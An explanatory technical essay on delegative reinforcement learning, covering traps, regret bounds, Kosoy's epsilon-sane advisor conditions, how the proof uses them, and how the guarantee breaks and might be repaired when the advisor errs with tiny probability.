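# What delegative reinforcement learning assumes about its advisor

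## Traps, regret and an agent that can hand over a decision

In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), a theoretical setting in machine learning, a program acts in a world it does not yet understand. At any moment it may pass the current decision to an outside advisor, usually a human, and watch what the advisor does. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed the setting from 2017 to 2019. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the central theorem, that such a program can come close to the best possible performance even where some mistakes are permanent, which learning by trial and error alone cannot guarantee. The theorem holds only for advisors who meet certain conditions, so how far it applies in practice depends on how realistic those conditions are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, described it in *New paper* (2019) as a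 step towards learning systems with a human in the loop and formal guarantees of performance and safety, but acknowledged that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

### Rewards, horizons and regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards. Each round, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Kosoy's version consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

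Since the rounds never end, adding up rewards requires some weighting. DRL uses a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now. The utility of a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where the factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. An agent that collects 1 in every round has utility 1. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter, and that number is the horizon: 100 rounds for γ = 0.99, and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The cut-off is soft. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define an effective horizon as the point after which only a chosen fraction of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 5 percent, that point comes after 299 rounds.

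Regret measures how well an agent has learned. It is the expected utility of the best policy for the environment minus the expected utility of the agent. Some regret is unavoidable, because the best policy suits the true environment from the first round, while the agent has to find out what that environment is. Theorists therefore ask whether regret shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1, which lengthens the horizon.

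A longer horizon shrinks the loss from an ordinary mistake. An agent that wastes ten rounds loses about 0.01 of utility at a horizon of 1,000 and about 0.0001 at a horizon of 100,000. A longer horizon does not help with a trap, which is a state from which the agent can never recover a fixed share of long-run value. The loss need not be total, so a state that limits the agent to a reward of 0.9 a round forever, when 1 was possible before, is also a trap. A state with zero reward is not a trap if the agent can leave it and carry on as before.

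A trap can seem like the better choice over a short horizon. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 percent of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. A single trip earns about 89 points in expectation by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. The direct route also has the higher expected total for the first 22 trips, but the safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip on. A robot that always goes through the crowd has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 trips.

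### Why trial and error cannot be safe

Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) addresses the difficulty that arises when an agent does not know where the traps are. Kosoy illustrates this with two environments. In the first, the agent starts in state s₁ and receives a reward of 1 each round for as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves permanently to state s₂, where it receives 0 whatever it does. The second environment is the same, but with *a* and *b* exchanged.

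Suppose an algorithm takes *a* in the first round with probability p. Nothing it has observed so far distinguishes the two environments, so p is the same in both. If *b* is the trap, the algorithm falls in immediately with probability 1 − p. The regret from falling in is γ, since the agent still collects the starting state's reward of 1, so regret is at least γ(1 − p). If *a* is the trap, the same reasoning gives regret of at least γp. The two lower bounds add up to γ, so regret is at least γ/2 in one of the environments. At long horizons this is close to one half. Better statistics cannot help, because the agent can only learn which action is the trap by taking one that might be. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call essentially the same problem "Heaven or Hell".

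An agent can have high regret even if it avoids actions that might be traps, as a toy problem with three actions shows. "Rest" gives a reward of 0.5 each round. Of the other two actions, A and B, one gives 1 each round and the other is a trap that leads to reward 0 forever, and the agent does not know which is which. (Rewards here depend on actions rather than states, but relabelling the states turns one description into the other.) While the agent rests, it gets 0.5 each round and learns nothing about A or B. Once it tries one of them, it can get 1 forever in one of the two possible worlds but gets 0 forever in the other, which is again at most 0.5 on average. Every policy therefore averages at most 0.5 across the two worlds, while the best policy for each world gets 1, so average regret is at least 0.5 for every value of γ.

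Resting forever is safe but has regret of exactly 0.5. If the reward for resting were 0.51, an agent that considered the two worlds equally likely and maximised expected utility would always rest. In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy called this kind of paralysis "Bayesian paranoia" and contrasted it with the opposite danger of falling into traps.

Agents that explore thoroughly run into the opposite danger. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in every computable environment. They proved that if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for a strongly optimal agent of this kind, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated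 that it could no longer destroy itself if it tried. The guarantee still holds in this outcome because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and in a trap the best policy does badly too.

### Assuming no traps, or starting again

Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid the problem in one of two ways. Many assume that the environment contains no traps. A common form of this assumption is ergodicity, which says that the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that authors present this as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

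The alternative is to learn in episodes. In one version, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. This makes the toy problem easy. With episodes of 100 rounds, an agent can try A and, if A is the trap, lose at most one episode before switching to B for good. At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the mistake adds about 0.01 to the agent's regret.

Another version has no real reset. It takes the results of earlier episodes as given and measures regret only against the best policy from the agent's present state. An agent that enters the trap in the first episode then has zero regret in all later ones, because every policy earns 0 there, so by this measure it has learned the environment. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this sort in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

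Neither approach suits Kosoy's examples, surgery and spacecraft control. A patient can die and a spacecraft can break, so these environments have traps, and starting a new episode can't undo the damage. A good simulator would provide the missing resets, and Kosoy's objection to using one applies only where the simulation leaves out relevant details of the physical world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations once they leave the laboratory. That seems right for general agents, but a machine with one narrow job might get by with a simulator.

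### Asking someone who knows

An agent that faces traps and cannot reset its environment needs information that it cannot safely collect. According to the 2017 post, no guarantee of optimality is possible if an action triggers a trap in some worlds and is necessary for high reward in others, and nothing observable distinguishes those worlds beforehand. Prior knowledge is one possible source of the missing information. Moldovan and Abbeel's method starts from a belief about the environment and allows only exploration policies that preserve a way back to a home state with some chosen probability. How much the agent can do then depends on how informative the belief is. In the toy problem, with even odds between the two worlds, the agent can only rest if the required probability is above one half.

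Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for tasks they can perform, and that the problem is getting it into the machine. Much of this knowledge is complex, partly intuitive and hard to specify formally, so Kosoy prefers to let the agent draw on it through a person during learning. In DRL, the agent has a special action for delegation, written ⊥, in addition to its ordinary actions. When the agent takes ⊥, the advisor chooses one of the ordinary actions, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the new state and the advisor's choice, and it learns from that choice without any explanation from the advisor.

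Kosoy credits the idea to Jeffery Clouse, who wrote a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), and a technical report of the same title in 1997. Clouse called the approach "ask for help". According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), the learner carried out the teacher's action as though it had chosen the action itself, and updated its policy from the resulting reward. Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. Under the uniform rule, the learner asked on a fixed percentage of time steps, spread throughout training. Under the uncertainty rule, it asked whenever its estimates of the available actions' long-run values were close together.

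García and Fernández note that similar action values are an unreliable sign of doubt. In a maze where every step is easy to undo, all actions really do have similar values, so a learner that knew the maze perfectly would still ask. The learner in the toy problem can fail in the opposite way. If its estimates all start at 0 and it rests for some rounds, it will rate resting near 0.5 and the untried actions A and B at 0. It treats this gap as confidence and stops asking, and its next exploratory move may be the trap. Kosoy's agent instead delegates when it is not sure that the action it wants to take is safe.

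Kosoy also wanted a proof, and knew of no earlier regret bound for a setting in which human help keeps the agent out of traps. The 2017 post had the advisor alone see the rewards, and in return it asked for an advisor whose choices came very close to optimal. A follow-up that October, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, let the agent see the rewards directly and asked for less. The 2019 paper keeps that arrangement. Its theorem, a bound on regret that falls to zero as γ approaches 1, relies on three assumptions about the advisor:

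- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every state, the advisor has at least some small chance of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.
- The advisor responds whenever the agent delegates, in any round.

The paper explicitly requires the advisor to be safe and to have at least a small chance ε of taking an optimal action. Kosoy calls an advisor who meets both conditions ε-sane. The paper also assumes that the advisor is always available, which is easier to overlook because it isn't listed as a condition. It is part of the definition of ⊥, which always produces an action.

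### The toy problem with an advisor

In this version of the toy problem, the agent has an advisor who knows which of A and B is the trap. Each time the agent delegates, the advisor usually rests, but takes the good action with probability ε and the trap action with probability δ. In the original theory, δ is zero.

The agent considers two hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. Under the first, A is good, B is a trap, and the advisor sometimes takes A but never B. Under the second, A and B are swapped. Without an advisor, the agent would have to risk the trap to learn which hypothesis is true. It can instead learn this safely by delegating until the advisor does something other than rest. If the advisor takes A, the agent rules out the hypothesis under which A is a trap, and from then on it takes A itself.

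With ε = 0.01, the advisor rests for 99 rounds on average before taking the good action, and the agent loses 0.5 in reward in each of those rounds. Its regret is about 0.045 at a horizon of 1,000 rounds and about 0.005 at a horizon of 10,000. Without an advisor, its regret could not fall below 0.5 on average. If the agent delegated in every round, it would earn the advisor's average of 0.505, so its regret would stay at 0.495 at any horizon.

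## The sane advisor: the exact assumptions and where the proof uses them

The advisor in the toy problem takes the good action one time in a hundred and never takes the trap. Kosoy's definition of an ε-sane advisor extends both properties to every state of any finite environment. The definition needs precise meanings for "safe" and "optimal in the long run", which differ more than one might expect.

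### Safe actions and optimal actions

Kosoy starts from two standard quantities. V(s, γ) is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach from state s at discount factor γ. Q(s, a, γ) is the highest expected utility still within reach if the agent takes action a in state s first:

Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ)R(s) + γ E[V(s′, γ)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. As γ approaches 1, the weight on the current reward vanishes and Q approaches a limit, Q⁰(s, a), which depends only on the reward still attainable after the action. The safe actions in s are those with the highest Q⁰, and Kosoy calls the set of them 𝒜⁰(s).

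The values for the toy problem are as follows, if A is the good action and B the trap. (The current reward here depends on the action.)

| Action | Q at a horizon of 1,000 | Q⁰ | Safe | Optimal in the long run | Advisor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.9995 | 1 | yes | no | 0.99 |
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |

Resting is safe because the agent can still take A in the next round and receive a reward of 1 per round from then on. One round of rest lowers utility by 0.0005 at this horizon and by nothing in the limit.

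In Kosoy's sense, a safe action keeps the expected long-run value at the best level still attainable. Kosoy describes these actions as those that don't enter traps, which fits the toy problem but is slightly loose in general, because 𝒜⁰(s) always contains at least one action, even where every option is dangerous. If a patient will die without an operation that succeeds 90 percent of the time, operating has a Q⁰ of 0.9 and waiting has a Q⁰ of 0, so operating is safe even though one patient in ten dies.

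The definition also needs a stricter set, since an advisor who rested forever would take only safe actions. An action is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest Q(s, a, γ) for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Kosoy writes 𝒜\*(s) for the set of these actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates the standard result that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy.

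The safe actions and the Blackwell-optimal actions are the first and last in a series of nested sets. For γ near 1, Q can be expanded in powers of 1 − γ, and the safe actions are those with the best constant term. Resting and A tie on that term, but on the next one resting loses 0.5(1 − γ) and A loses nothing. A Blackwell-optimal action is still among the best after every term has been compared in order. Kosoy's first version of the theorem required only an action that is among the best after the 1 − γ term. A later post, *more precise regret bound for drl*, required full Blackwell optimality and noted that the weaker requirement would still work but would add a term to the bound.

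The condition that γ be "sufficiently close to 1" can require a very long horizon. Suppose a machine can earn 0.5 a round as it is, or stop for 100 rounds for an upgrade and earn 1 a round afterwards. The upgrade is worth γ¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 0.5 only at horizons above about 145 rounds. Upgrading is therefore Blackwell optimal, but it is the wrong choice for anyone with a shorter horizon. Kosoy's theorem applies only where γ is above this kind of threshold under every hypothesis. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that with random transitions the necessary horizon can be of order 2^(n/3) for n states, which is around a billion rounds for 90 states. That is a worst case, and many ordinary tasks probably have thresholds closer to the upgrade's.

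### The definition

An advisor's policy υ assigns a probability υ(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Definition 8 of the 2019 paper calls υ ε-sane, for some ε between 0 and 1, if in every state s

- υ(a | s) is above zero only for actions in 𝒜⁰(s), and
- υ(a | s) is above ε for at least one action in 𝒜\*(s).

The first condition is the safety clause and the second is the optimality clause. The toy advisor meets the safety clause because it never takes B. It meets the optimality clause for any ε below 0.01, and we can use 0.01 as its ε because the difference doesn't matter here. The safety clause allows no exceptions, so an advisor who takes a trap action once in a billion rounds is not sane for any ε.

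In other respects sanity is a low standard. Kosoy's example is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state where each action, or arm, has its own average reward. No arm does permanent harm, so every action is safe, and an advisor who picks among m arms uniformly at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/m. If one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, this advisor averages 0.1 a round, so an agent that always delegated would have a regret of 0.9 at every horizon.

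Permanent delegation would also fail under the much stricter advisor assumptions of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the discussion below that post, Kosoy considers a trap action, a harmless action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. An advisor can meet the requirements there by almost always avoiding the trap and only slightly preferring the rewarding action to the harmless one. Such an advisor gets a reward of little more than one half on its own, while an agent that learns from it gets close to 1. The algorithm therefore has to make the agent do better than its advisor without testing a trap.

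### The algorithm

The agent begins with N hypotheses. Each consists of a transition rule and an advisor policy that is ε-sane under that rule, and the true pair must be one of them. The algorithm also has two settings, an interval length T and a probability threshold η.

1. The agent gives every hypothesis a probability of 1/N.
2. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random, using the current probabilities as weights.
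3. In each round, it looks up an action that is Blackwell optimal under the drawn hypothesis and that the advisor, under the same hypothesis, takes with probability above ε. This is the intended action.
4. It checks the intended action against every surviving hypothesis. If the advisor has some chance of taking that action in the current state under all of them, the agent takes it. If the chance is zero under even one, the agent delegates.
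5. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
6. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then in each remaining round it takes any action that passes the check in step 4, or delegates if none does.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of posterior sampling, in which an agent acts for a while as though one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. The safety comes from step 4, which checks whether the advisor could take an action rather than directly checking whether the action is a trap. If the advisor is sane, every action it could take is safe.

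The check uses hypotheses about the advisor rather than a record of past advice, so the agent can act alone in a state where it has never seen the advisor act. Suppose the toy problem is spread over fifty rooms, and either A is good in all of them or B is. If the advisor's choice in one room revealed which action is good there, the agent would know which is good in all fifty.

Step 6 lets the agent take calculated risks by discarding unlikely hypotheses. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could still block an action and keep the agent delegating for a very long time. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1) over the whole run, and then the check in step 4 no longer protects the agent. So even with a perfectly sane advisor, the agent avoids traps only with high probability, and η has to shrink as the horizon grows.

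In the toy problem, N is 2. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never take the agent's intended action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. While the advisor rests, the agent continues to give each hypothesis a probability of one half, because resting is equally likely under both. It stops delegating once the advisor takes A, the good action.

This takes 100 delegations on average, counting the last one. About half of runs need at most 69, and one in twenty needs more than 298. If the agent was acting on the wrong hypothesis when the advisor revealed the answer, it may rest until the interval ends. From the next interval on, it takes A in every round.

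### What the theorem guarantees

Corollary 1 of Kosoy's paper states that for long enough horizons and suitable choices of η and T, whichever hypothesis is true,

regret < C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + m) · (t + 1)]^(1/4)

C is a constant that is the same for every problem, and m is the number of actions. A non-fatal mistake reduces utility by at most about (1 − γ)t. Formally, t is the steepest rate at which the value V(s, γ) changes as γ rises towards 1, taken over all states and averaged over the hypotheses.

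The bound falls slowly because it scales with the one-quarter power of 1 − γ, so halving it takes a horizon 16 times longer. Over a horizon of H rounds, the bound on total lost reward is of order H^(3/4). *Improved regret bound for DRL*, a short follow-up note, chooses η and T differently, which changes how the bound depends on the other quantities but leaves the exponent on 1 − γ at one quarter.

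The corollary also bounds how many times the agent delegates to its advisor. With high probability, this number is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) over the agent's entire infinite run, not just the first horizon. Making the horizon 16 times longer therefore roughly doubles the number of delegations, so the share of the horizon spent delegating falls to about an eighth of its previous value.

The bound is very loose for an easy problem. In the toy problem m is 3 and t is 0.5, so Ξ is about 9.1. If C were 1, the bound at a horizon of 10,000 rounds would be 0.91, barely below the maximum possible regret of 1. The actual regret is about 0.005. The theorem is more useful as a proof that learning is possible at a given rate than as an estimate of how an agent would perform.

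The number of states affects Kosoy's bound only through t. Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows linearly with the number of states, but Corollary 1 uses N, the number of hypotheses, instead. In the fifty-room example, N is still 2. Plaut and colleagues are right that the method depends on a finite list of hypotheses, because exact Bayesian updating is intractable without some strong assumption of this kind.

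### Where the proof uses each clause

Corollary 1 follows from a more general bound, Theorem 1, in which η and T are still free. Averaged over the N hypotheses, regret is at most a constant times

ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + m) / η²

Each of the four terms covers a different way of losing reward.

The term ηN accounts for the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis. Kosoy first analyses an imaginary setting in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever its probability falls below η, so the agent never discards it. The real setting departs from the imaginary one with a probability of order ηN, so Kosoy can carry out the proof in the imaginary setting and add this term at the end.

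The safety clause, which the proof uses twice, produces t/T. First, it makes the agent's own actions safe. The true hypothesis always survives in the imaginary setting, so the real advisor could take any action that passes step 4, and the clause puts all such actions in 𝒜⁰(s). Second, it makes delegated actions safe, since the advisor chooses them. Every action that affects the environment therefore preserves long-run value on average.

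Let V⁰(s) be the best long-run value still attainable from state s. The proof shows that the expected value of V⁰ stays constant as the agent acts. (In the patient example, V⁰ is 0.9 before the operation. Afterwards it is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9.) The optimal policy also keeps this expected value constant, so at the end of any interval the agent's long-run prospects are on average no worse than if it had acted optimally throughout that interval, apart from a correction of at most 2t(1 − γ) because γ is not quite 1. Discounting makes all but about the first 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals negligible, so the corrections add up to order t/T.

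This step lets Kosoy treat one continuous life almost as if it were divided into episodes. Most of the remaining proof compares rewards within single intervals. That comparison would be useless if an interval could end in a trap, because the agent would lose a fixed share of utility whatever the value of T.

The square-root term is the reward the agent loses by acting on the wrong hypothesis, and bounding it requires neither clause about the advisor. If the agent follows a plan made for the wrong hypothesis and earns less than the right plan would have earned, the rewards are evidence about which hypothesis is true. The agent can therefore lose reward in this way only while it still has something to learn about which hypothesis is true.

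The last term is the loss from delegating, and the proof uses the optimality clause here. Kosoy measures the agent's uncertainty by its entropy, which starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero. If each delegation reduces the entropy by at least some fixed amount on average, the expected number of delegations is bounded.

To see why each one must remove something, consider what happens when the agent delegates over an intended action. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε. Under at least one other surviving hypothesis, the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. Whether the advisor takes the action is therefore informative, and Kosoy proves that the expected fall in entropy is at least

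η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

which for small ε is about 0.37ηε. The expected number of delegations is then at most of order ln N/(ηε). (When the drawn hypothesis is already gone and no action passes the check, whatever the advisor does was impossible under some surviving hypothesis, so the agent learns from that too.)

In the toy problem, entropy starts at ln 2, or 0.693. A delegation removes all of it with probability 0.01 and none of it otherwise, so it removes 0.00693 on average, and the expected number of delegations is 100. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, Kosoy's settings are an η of about 0.23 and intervals of 3 or 4 rounds. With those settings, the general inequality allows about 830 delegations, because it also has to cover less convenient sets of hypotheses.

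Converting the number of delegations into lost reward introduces further factors. Kosoy in effect treats every interval that contains a delegation as earning no reward, which introduces the factor T. A second factor of 1/η arises because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the agent's probability of drawing it is only guaranteed to be at least η.

The proof also uses the optimality clause in step 3, to guarantee that under every hypothesis there is an optimal plan made up entirely of actions the advisor might take. Without the clause, the best action in some state could be one the advisor never takes. That action would fail the check even under the true hypothesis, so no amount of delegation would make it pass.

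In the general bound, a smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but makes it delegate more, while longer intervals (larger T) reduce the t/T term but raise the last two terms. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4), which is the rate in Corollary 1. Because these choices of η and T depend on γ, the designer must fix the horizon in advance. No version of the algorithm starts with a short horizon and extends it while running.

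### What the formalism takes for granted

Definition 8 covers only which actions the advisor might take. The proof also depends on assumptions that are not stated as conditions on the advisor. These are in Definition 9, which merges the environment and the advisor into a single MDP as the agent experiences it, and in the set-up of Theorem 1.

- The advisor always answers, since the probabilities of its actions under ⊥ add up to 1.
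- The answer takes effect in the same round. The environment does not move on while the advisor thinks.
- Delegating is free. Rewards depend on the state alone, so the agent loses only what the advisor's choice loses. This one is easy to relax. Kosoy notes in the 2017 post that its proof adapts to a penalty for each delegation, and in the later setting a fixed fee would add a cost of order (1 − γ)^(3/4), which vanishes faster than the main bound.
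- The advisor's policy never changes. It is a function of the current state, so the advisor does not learn, tire, remember earlier requests or react to how the agent has behaved. The entropy argument relies on this, because it treats all delegations as evidence about one fixed policy.
- The agent sees exactly which action the advisor took. Seeing only the resulting state would not always be enough, since two actions can lead to the same next state here and differ elsewhere.
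- The advisor has the agent's full set of actions. With the optimality clause, this means that in every state some optimal action for the machine is one that the advisor can perform and sometimes does. A human advisor would fail this wherever the best action depends on machine speed or precision.
- The advisor and the agent share one reward function. All N hypotheses use the same rewards, and the advisor is sane with respect to those rewards, so the theorem has nothing to offer if the designer has written down the wrong ones.
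- The advisor is sane in every state. Both clauses apply to all states in the model, including those that the advisor would never have reached alone and that arise only because the agent went there.

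## Never entering a trap: why one chance in a billion matters

A sane advisor has exactly zero probability of taking a trap action. Nobody could confirm this about a real person by watching, because even a million safe rounds in a row would rule out only error rates above about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence. Under the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper, even a tiny chance of error removes the protection entirely, because the agent treats any action the advisor might take as proven safe.

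### The toy problem with a fallible advisor

Suppose the toy advisor takes the good action with probability ε = 0.01, as before, takes the trap action with probability δ = 10⁻⁹, and otherwise rests. Suppose also that the agent knows all this and is unsure only which action is which. Its two hypotheses now give the advisor these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Rest | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is good, B is the trap | about 0.99 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |
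| B is good, A is the trap | about 0.99 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |

In the first round the agent draws a hypothesis, say the one in which A is good, and intends to take A. It then checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking A under every surviving hypothesis. The chance is 0.01 under one and 10⁻⁹ under the other. Neither is zero, so the agent takes A without delegating. Half the time it has drawn the wrong hypothesis and ends up in the trap.

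The agent's regret is therefore about 0.5, the same as with no advisor, although the advisor would have run a risk of only one in a billion in that round. Making δ smaller does not help unless it reaches 0, where the agent never enters the trap. Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent never delegates and enters the trap with probability one half.

The same thing happens in any environment where every hypothesis gives every action some positive probability. No action can fail the check, so the agent never delegates, and the algorithm becomes ordinary posterior sampling with no defence against traps. A designer who modelled the advisor with a neural network would probably have this problem immediately, because networks that predict choices usually end in a softmax function, which gives every option a probability above zero.

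The agent would do far better in the toy problem if it wrongly believed that the advisor never errs. It would then delegate until the advisor did something other than rest, and the chance that this action was the trap is δ/(ε + δ), or about one in ten million. But suppose an agent with the same belief faces the fifty rooms from the earlier example, each with a separate trap that loses it only that room's reward. A is the good action everywhere, but in the first room the advisor takes B by mistake and gets a reward of 0. Under the true hypothesis the advisor could not have taken B, and under the other one B could not have led to a reward of 0. Both hypotheses drop to probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Kosoy lets the agent behave arbitrarily then, which is harmless in the original theory because it can happen only after the agent has discarded the true hypothesis.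 An agent that allowed for a 10⁻⁹ chance of a slip would correctly conclude that the advisor had slipped and that A was good in the other 49 rooms.

### The step of the proof that fails

The theorem does not cover an advisor with δ above zero, so this case does not contradict it. The first use of the safety clause, which makes the agent's own actions safe, fails for such an advisor. The true advisor might still take any action that passes the check, but some of those actions are now traps. The expected value of V⁰, the best long-run value still attainable, therefore no longer stays constant.

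In the toy problem, V⁰ starts at 1 and falls to an average of 0.5 after one round. At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the proof allows a loss of about 0.0001 per interval at this point, so the actual loss of 0.5 is about 5,000 times what the proof allows.

The loss from falling into the trap appears only in the step of the proof that connects one interval to the next. The agent makes no delegations, so the delegation term is as small as it could be. If the agent fell into the trap, it soon learns from the reward of 0 which hypothesis is true, and from then on it does as well as any policy could from inside the trap.

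One use of the safety clause is also more fragile than the other. When the advisor acts, a δ of 10⁻⁹ lowers the expected V⁰ by at most 10⁻⁹ per delegation. The large effect comes entirely from the agent's own actions, which suggests changing the agent's test and accepting the advisor's small error rate.

### Cohen's question

Michael Cohen, who also co-wrote the 2020 study of agents that explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated, raised the problem in 2021. Cohen had announced a paper on imitation learning in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Kosoy commented that the paper's method, asking for help when plausible models disagree, was the one DRL uses. Cohen replied by asking whether there was then no limit on the probability that Kosoy's agent would enter a trap that the demonstrator (the person being imitated) enters with probability 10⁻⁹.

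Kosoy confirmed that the paper assumes the advisor has exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action. Kosoy said the result was straightforward to extend to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with probability δ, provided δ is much smaller than ε, but that only the zero-probability case had been worked out in detail.

Cohen's own guarantee instead bounds the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. The imitator takes each action with a deliberately underestimated probability and asks for help the rest of the time. In a simplified version for the toy problem, it would give each action the lower of the two probabilities in the table above. It would rest in 99 percent of rounds, take A and B one time in a billion each, and ask in the remaining 1 percent. The procedure doesn't depend on whether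 a probability is exactly zero, so if the demonstrator slips once in a billion rounds, the imitator slips about that often.

This lowers the imitator's reward. After about 10,000 rounds it would typically have seen the advisor take A, and from then on it would behave like the advisor and earn 0.505 a round. According to Kosoy, the two results differ because Cohen wants a good imitation, whereas DRL aims for near-optimal performance that the advisor does not achieve, and this goal requires stronger assumptions.

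A common safeguard penalises a learning agent for straying from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this is unreliable when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what someone would do. If the trusted policy takes an action once in a billion times, the usual penalty for always taking it is ln(10⁹), or about 21 units, and a large enough reward outweighs that. Step 4 of Kosoy's algorithm applies no penalty to such an action.

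### A threshold in place of the zero

Kosoy did not spell out the extension in the exchange with Cohen, so the following is a possible reconstruction that uses the structure of the 2019 proof.

Suppose that, under every hypothesis and in every state, the advisor takes unsafe actions with total probability at most δ and takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability above ε. Step 4 of the algorithm then uses a threshold θ between δ and ε. The agent takes its intended action only if, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor takes that action with probability above θ. Otherwise, the agent delegates.

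This makes the agent's own actions safe again as long as the true hypothesis survives. Any action that passes the check is then one that the advisor really takes with probability above θ, and the advisor never takes an unsafe action with probability above δ, which is lower than θ. The stricter check also blocks some harmless actions that the advisor seldom takes, but the agent doesn't need them, because its plans use only actions that the advisor takes with probability above ε.

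The proof also has to show that delegation still teaches the agent something. A hypothesis that blocks the intended action may now give it a probability of up to θ instead of zero, so a single appearance of the action shifts the odds without ruling that hypothesis out. But the drawn hypothesis still gives the action more than ε, so the two predict different frequencies, and standard inequalities bound the information from below. The expected number of delegations in such cases is at most

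8ε ln N / (η(ε − θ)²)

If θ is no more than half of ε, this is of order ln N/(ηε), as before. As θ approaches ε the bound grows without limit, because the agent needs more and more observations to tell the two frequencies apart. (If the agent has already discarded the drawn hypothesis and no action passes, some action must still have an average probability of at least 1 in m, where m is the number of actions, while some surviving hypothesis gives it θ or less. Delegating is informative then too.)

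The remaining change is that delegated actions are no longer perfectly safe. Each carries a risk of at most δ, so the regret bound gains a term equal to δ times the expected number of delegations.

In the toy problem, a threshold of 0.001 works. The agent intends to take A but delegates, because the advisor would take A with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ under the other hypothesis, in which A is the trap. After about 100 delegations, the advisor takes A. This is ten million times more likely if A is good, so the probability of the other hypothesis drops to about 10⁻⁷. That is below any reasonable η, so the agent discards that hypothesis and takes A from then on.

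The agent's total risk is about 100 delegations at 10⁻⁹ each, or one in ten million. An advisor who acted alone for 10⁸ rounds would run the same small risk every round and would enter the trap with a probability of about 10 percent. The agent is roughly a million times safer than the advisor it learned from, because it soon stops needing advice. For other values of δ, the chance of entering the trap is:

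| δ | Agent with the original check | Agent with the threshold | Advisor alone for 10⁸ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | almost certain |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 100 | almost certain |

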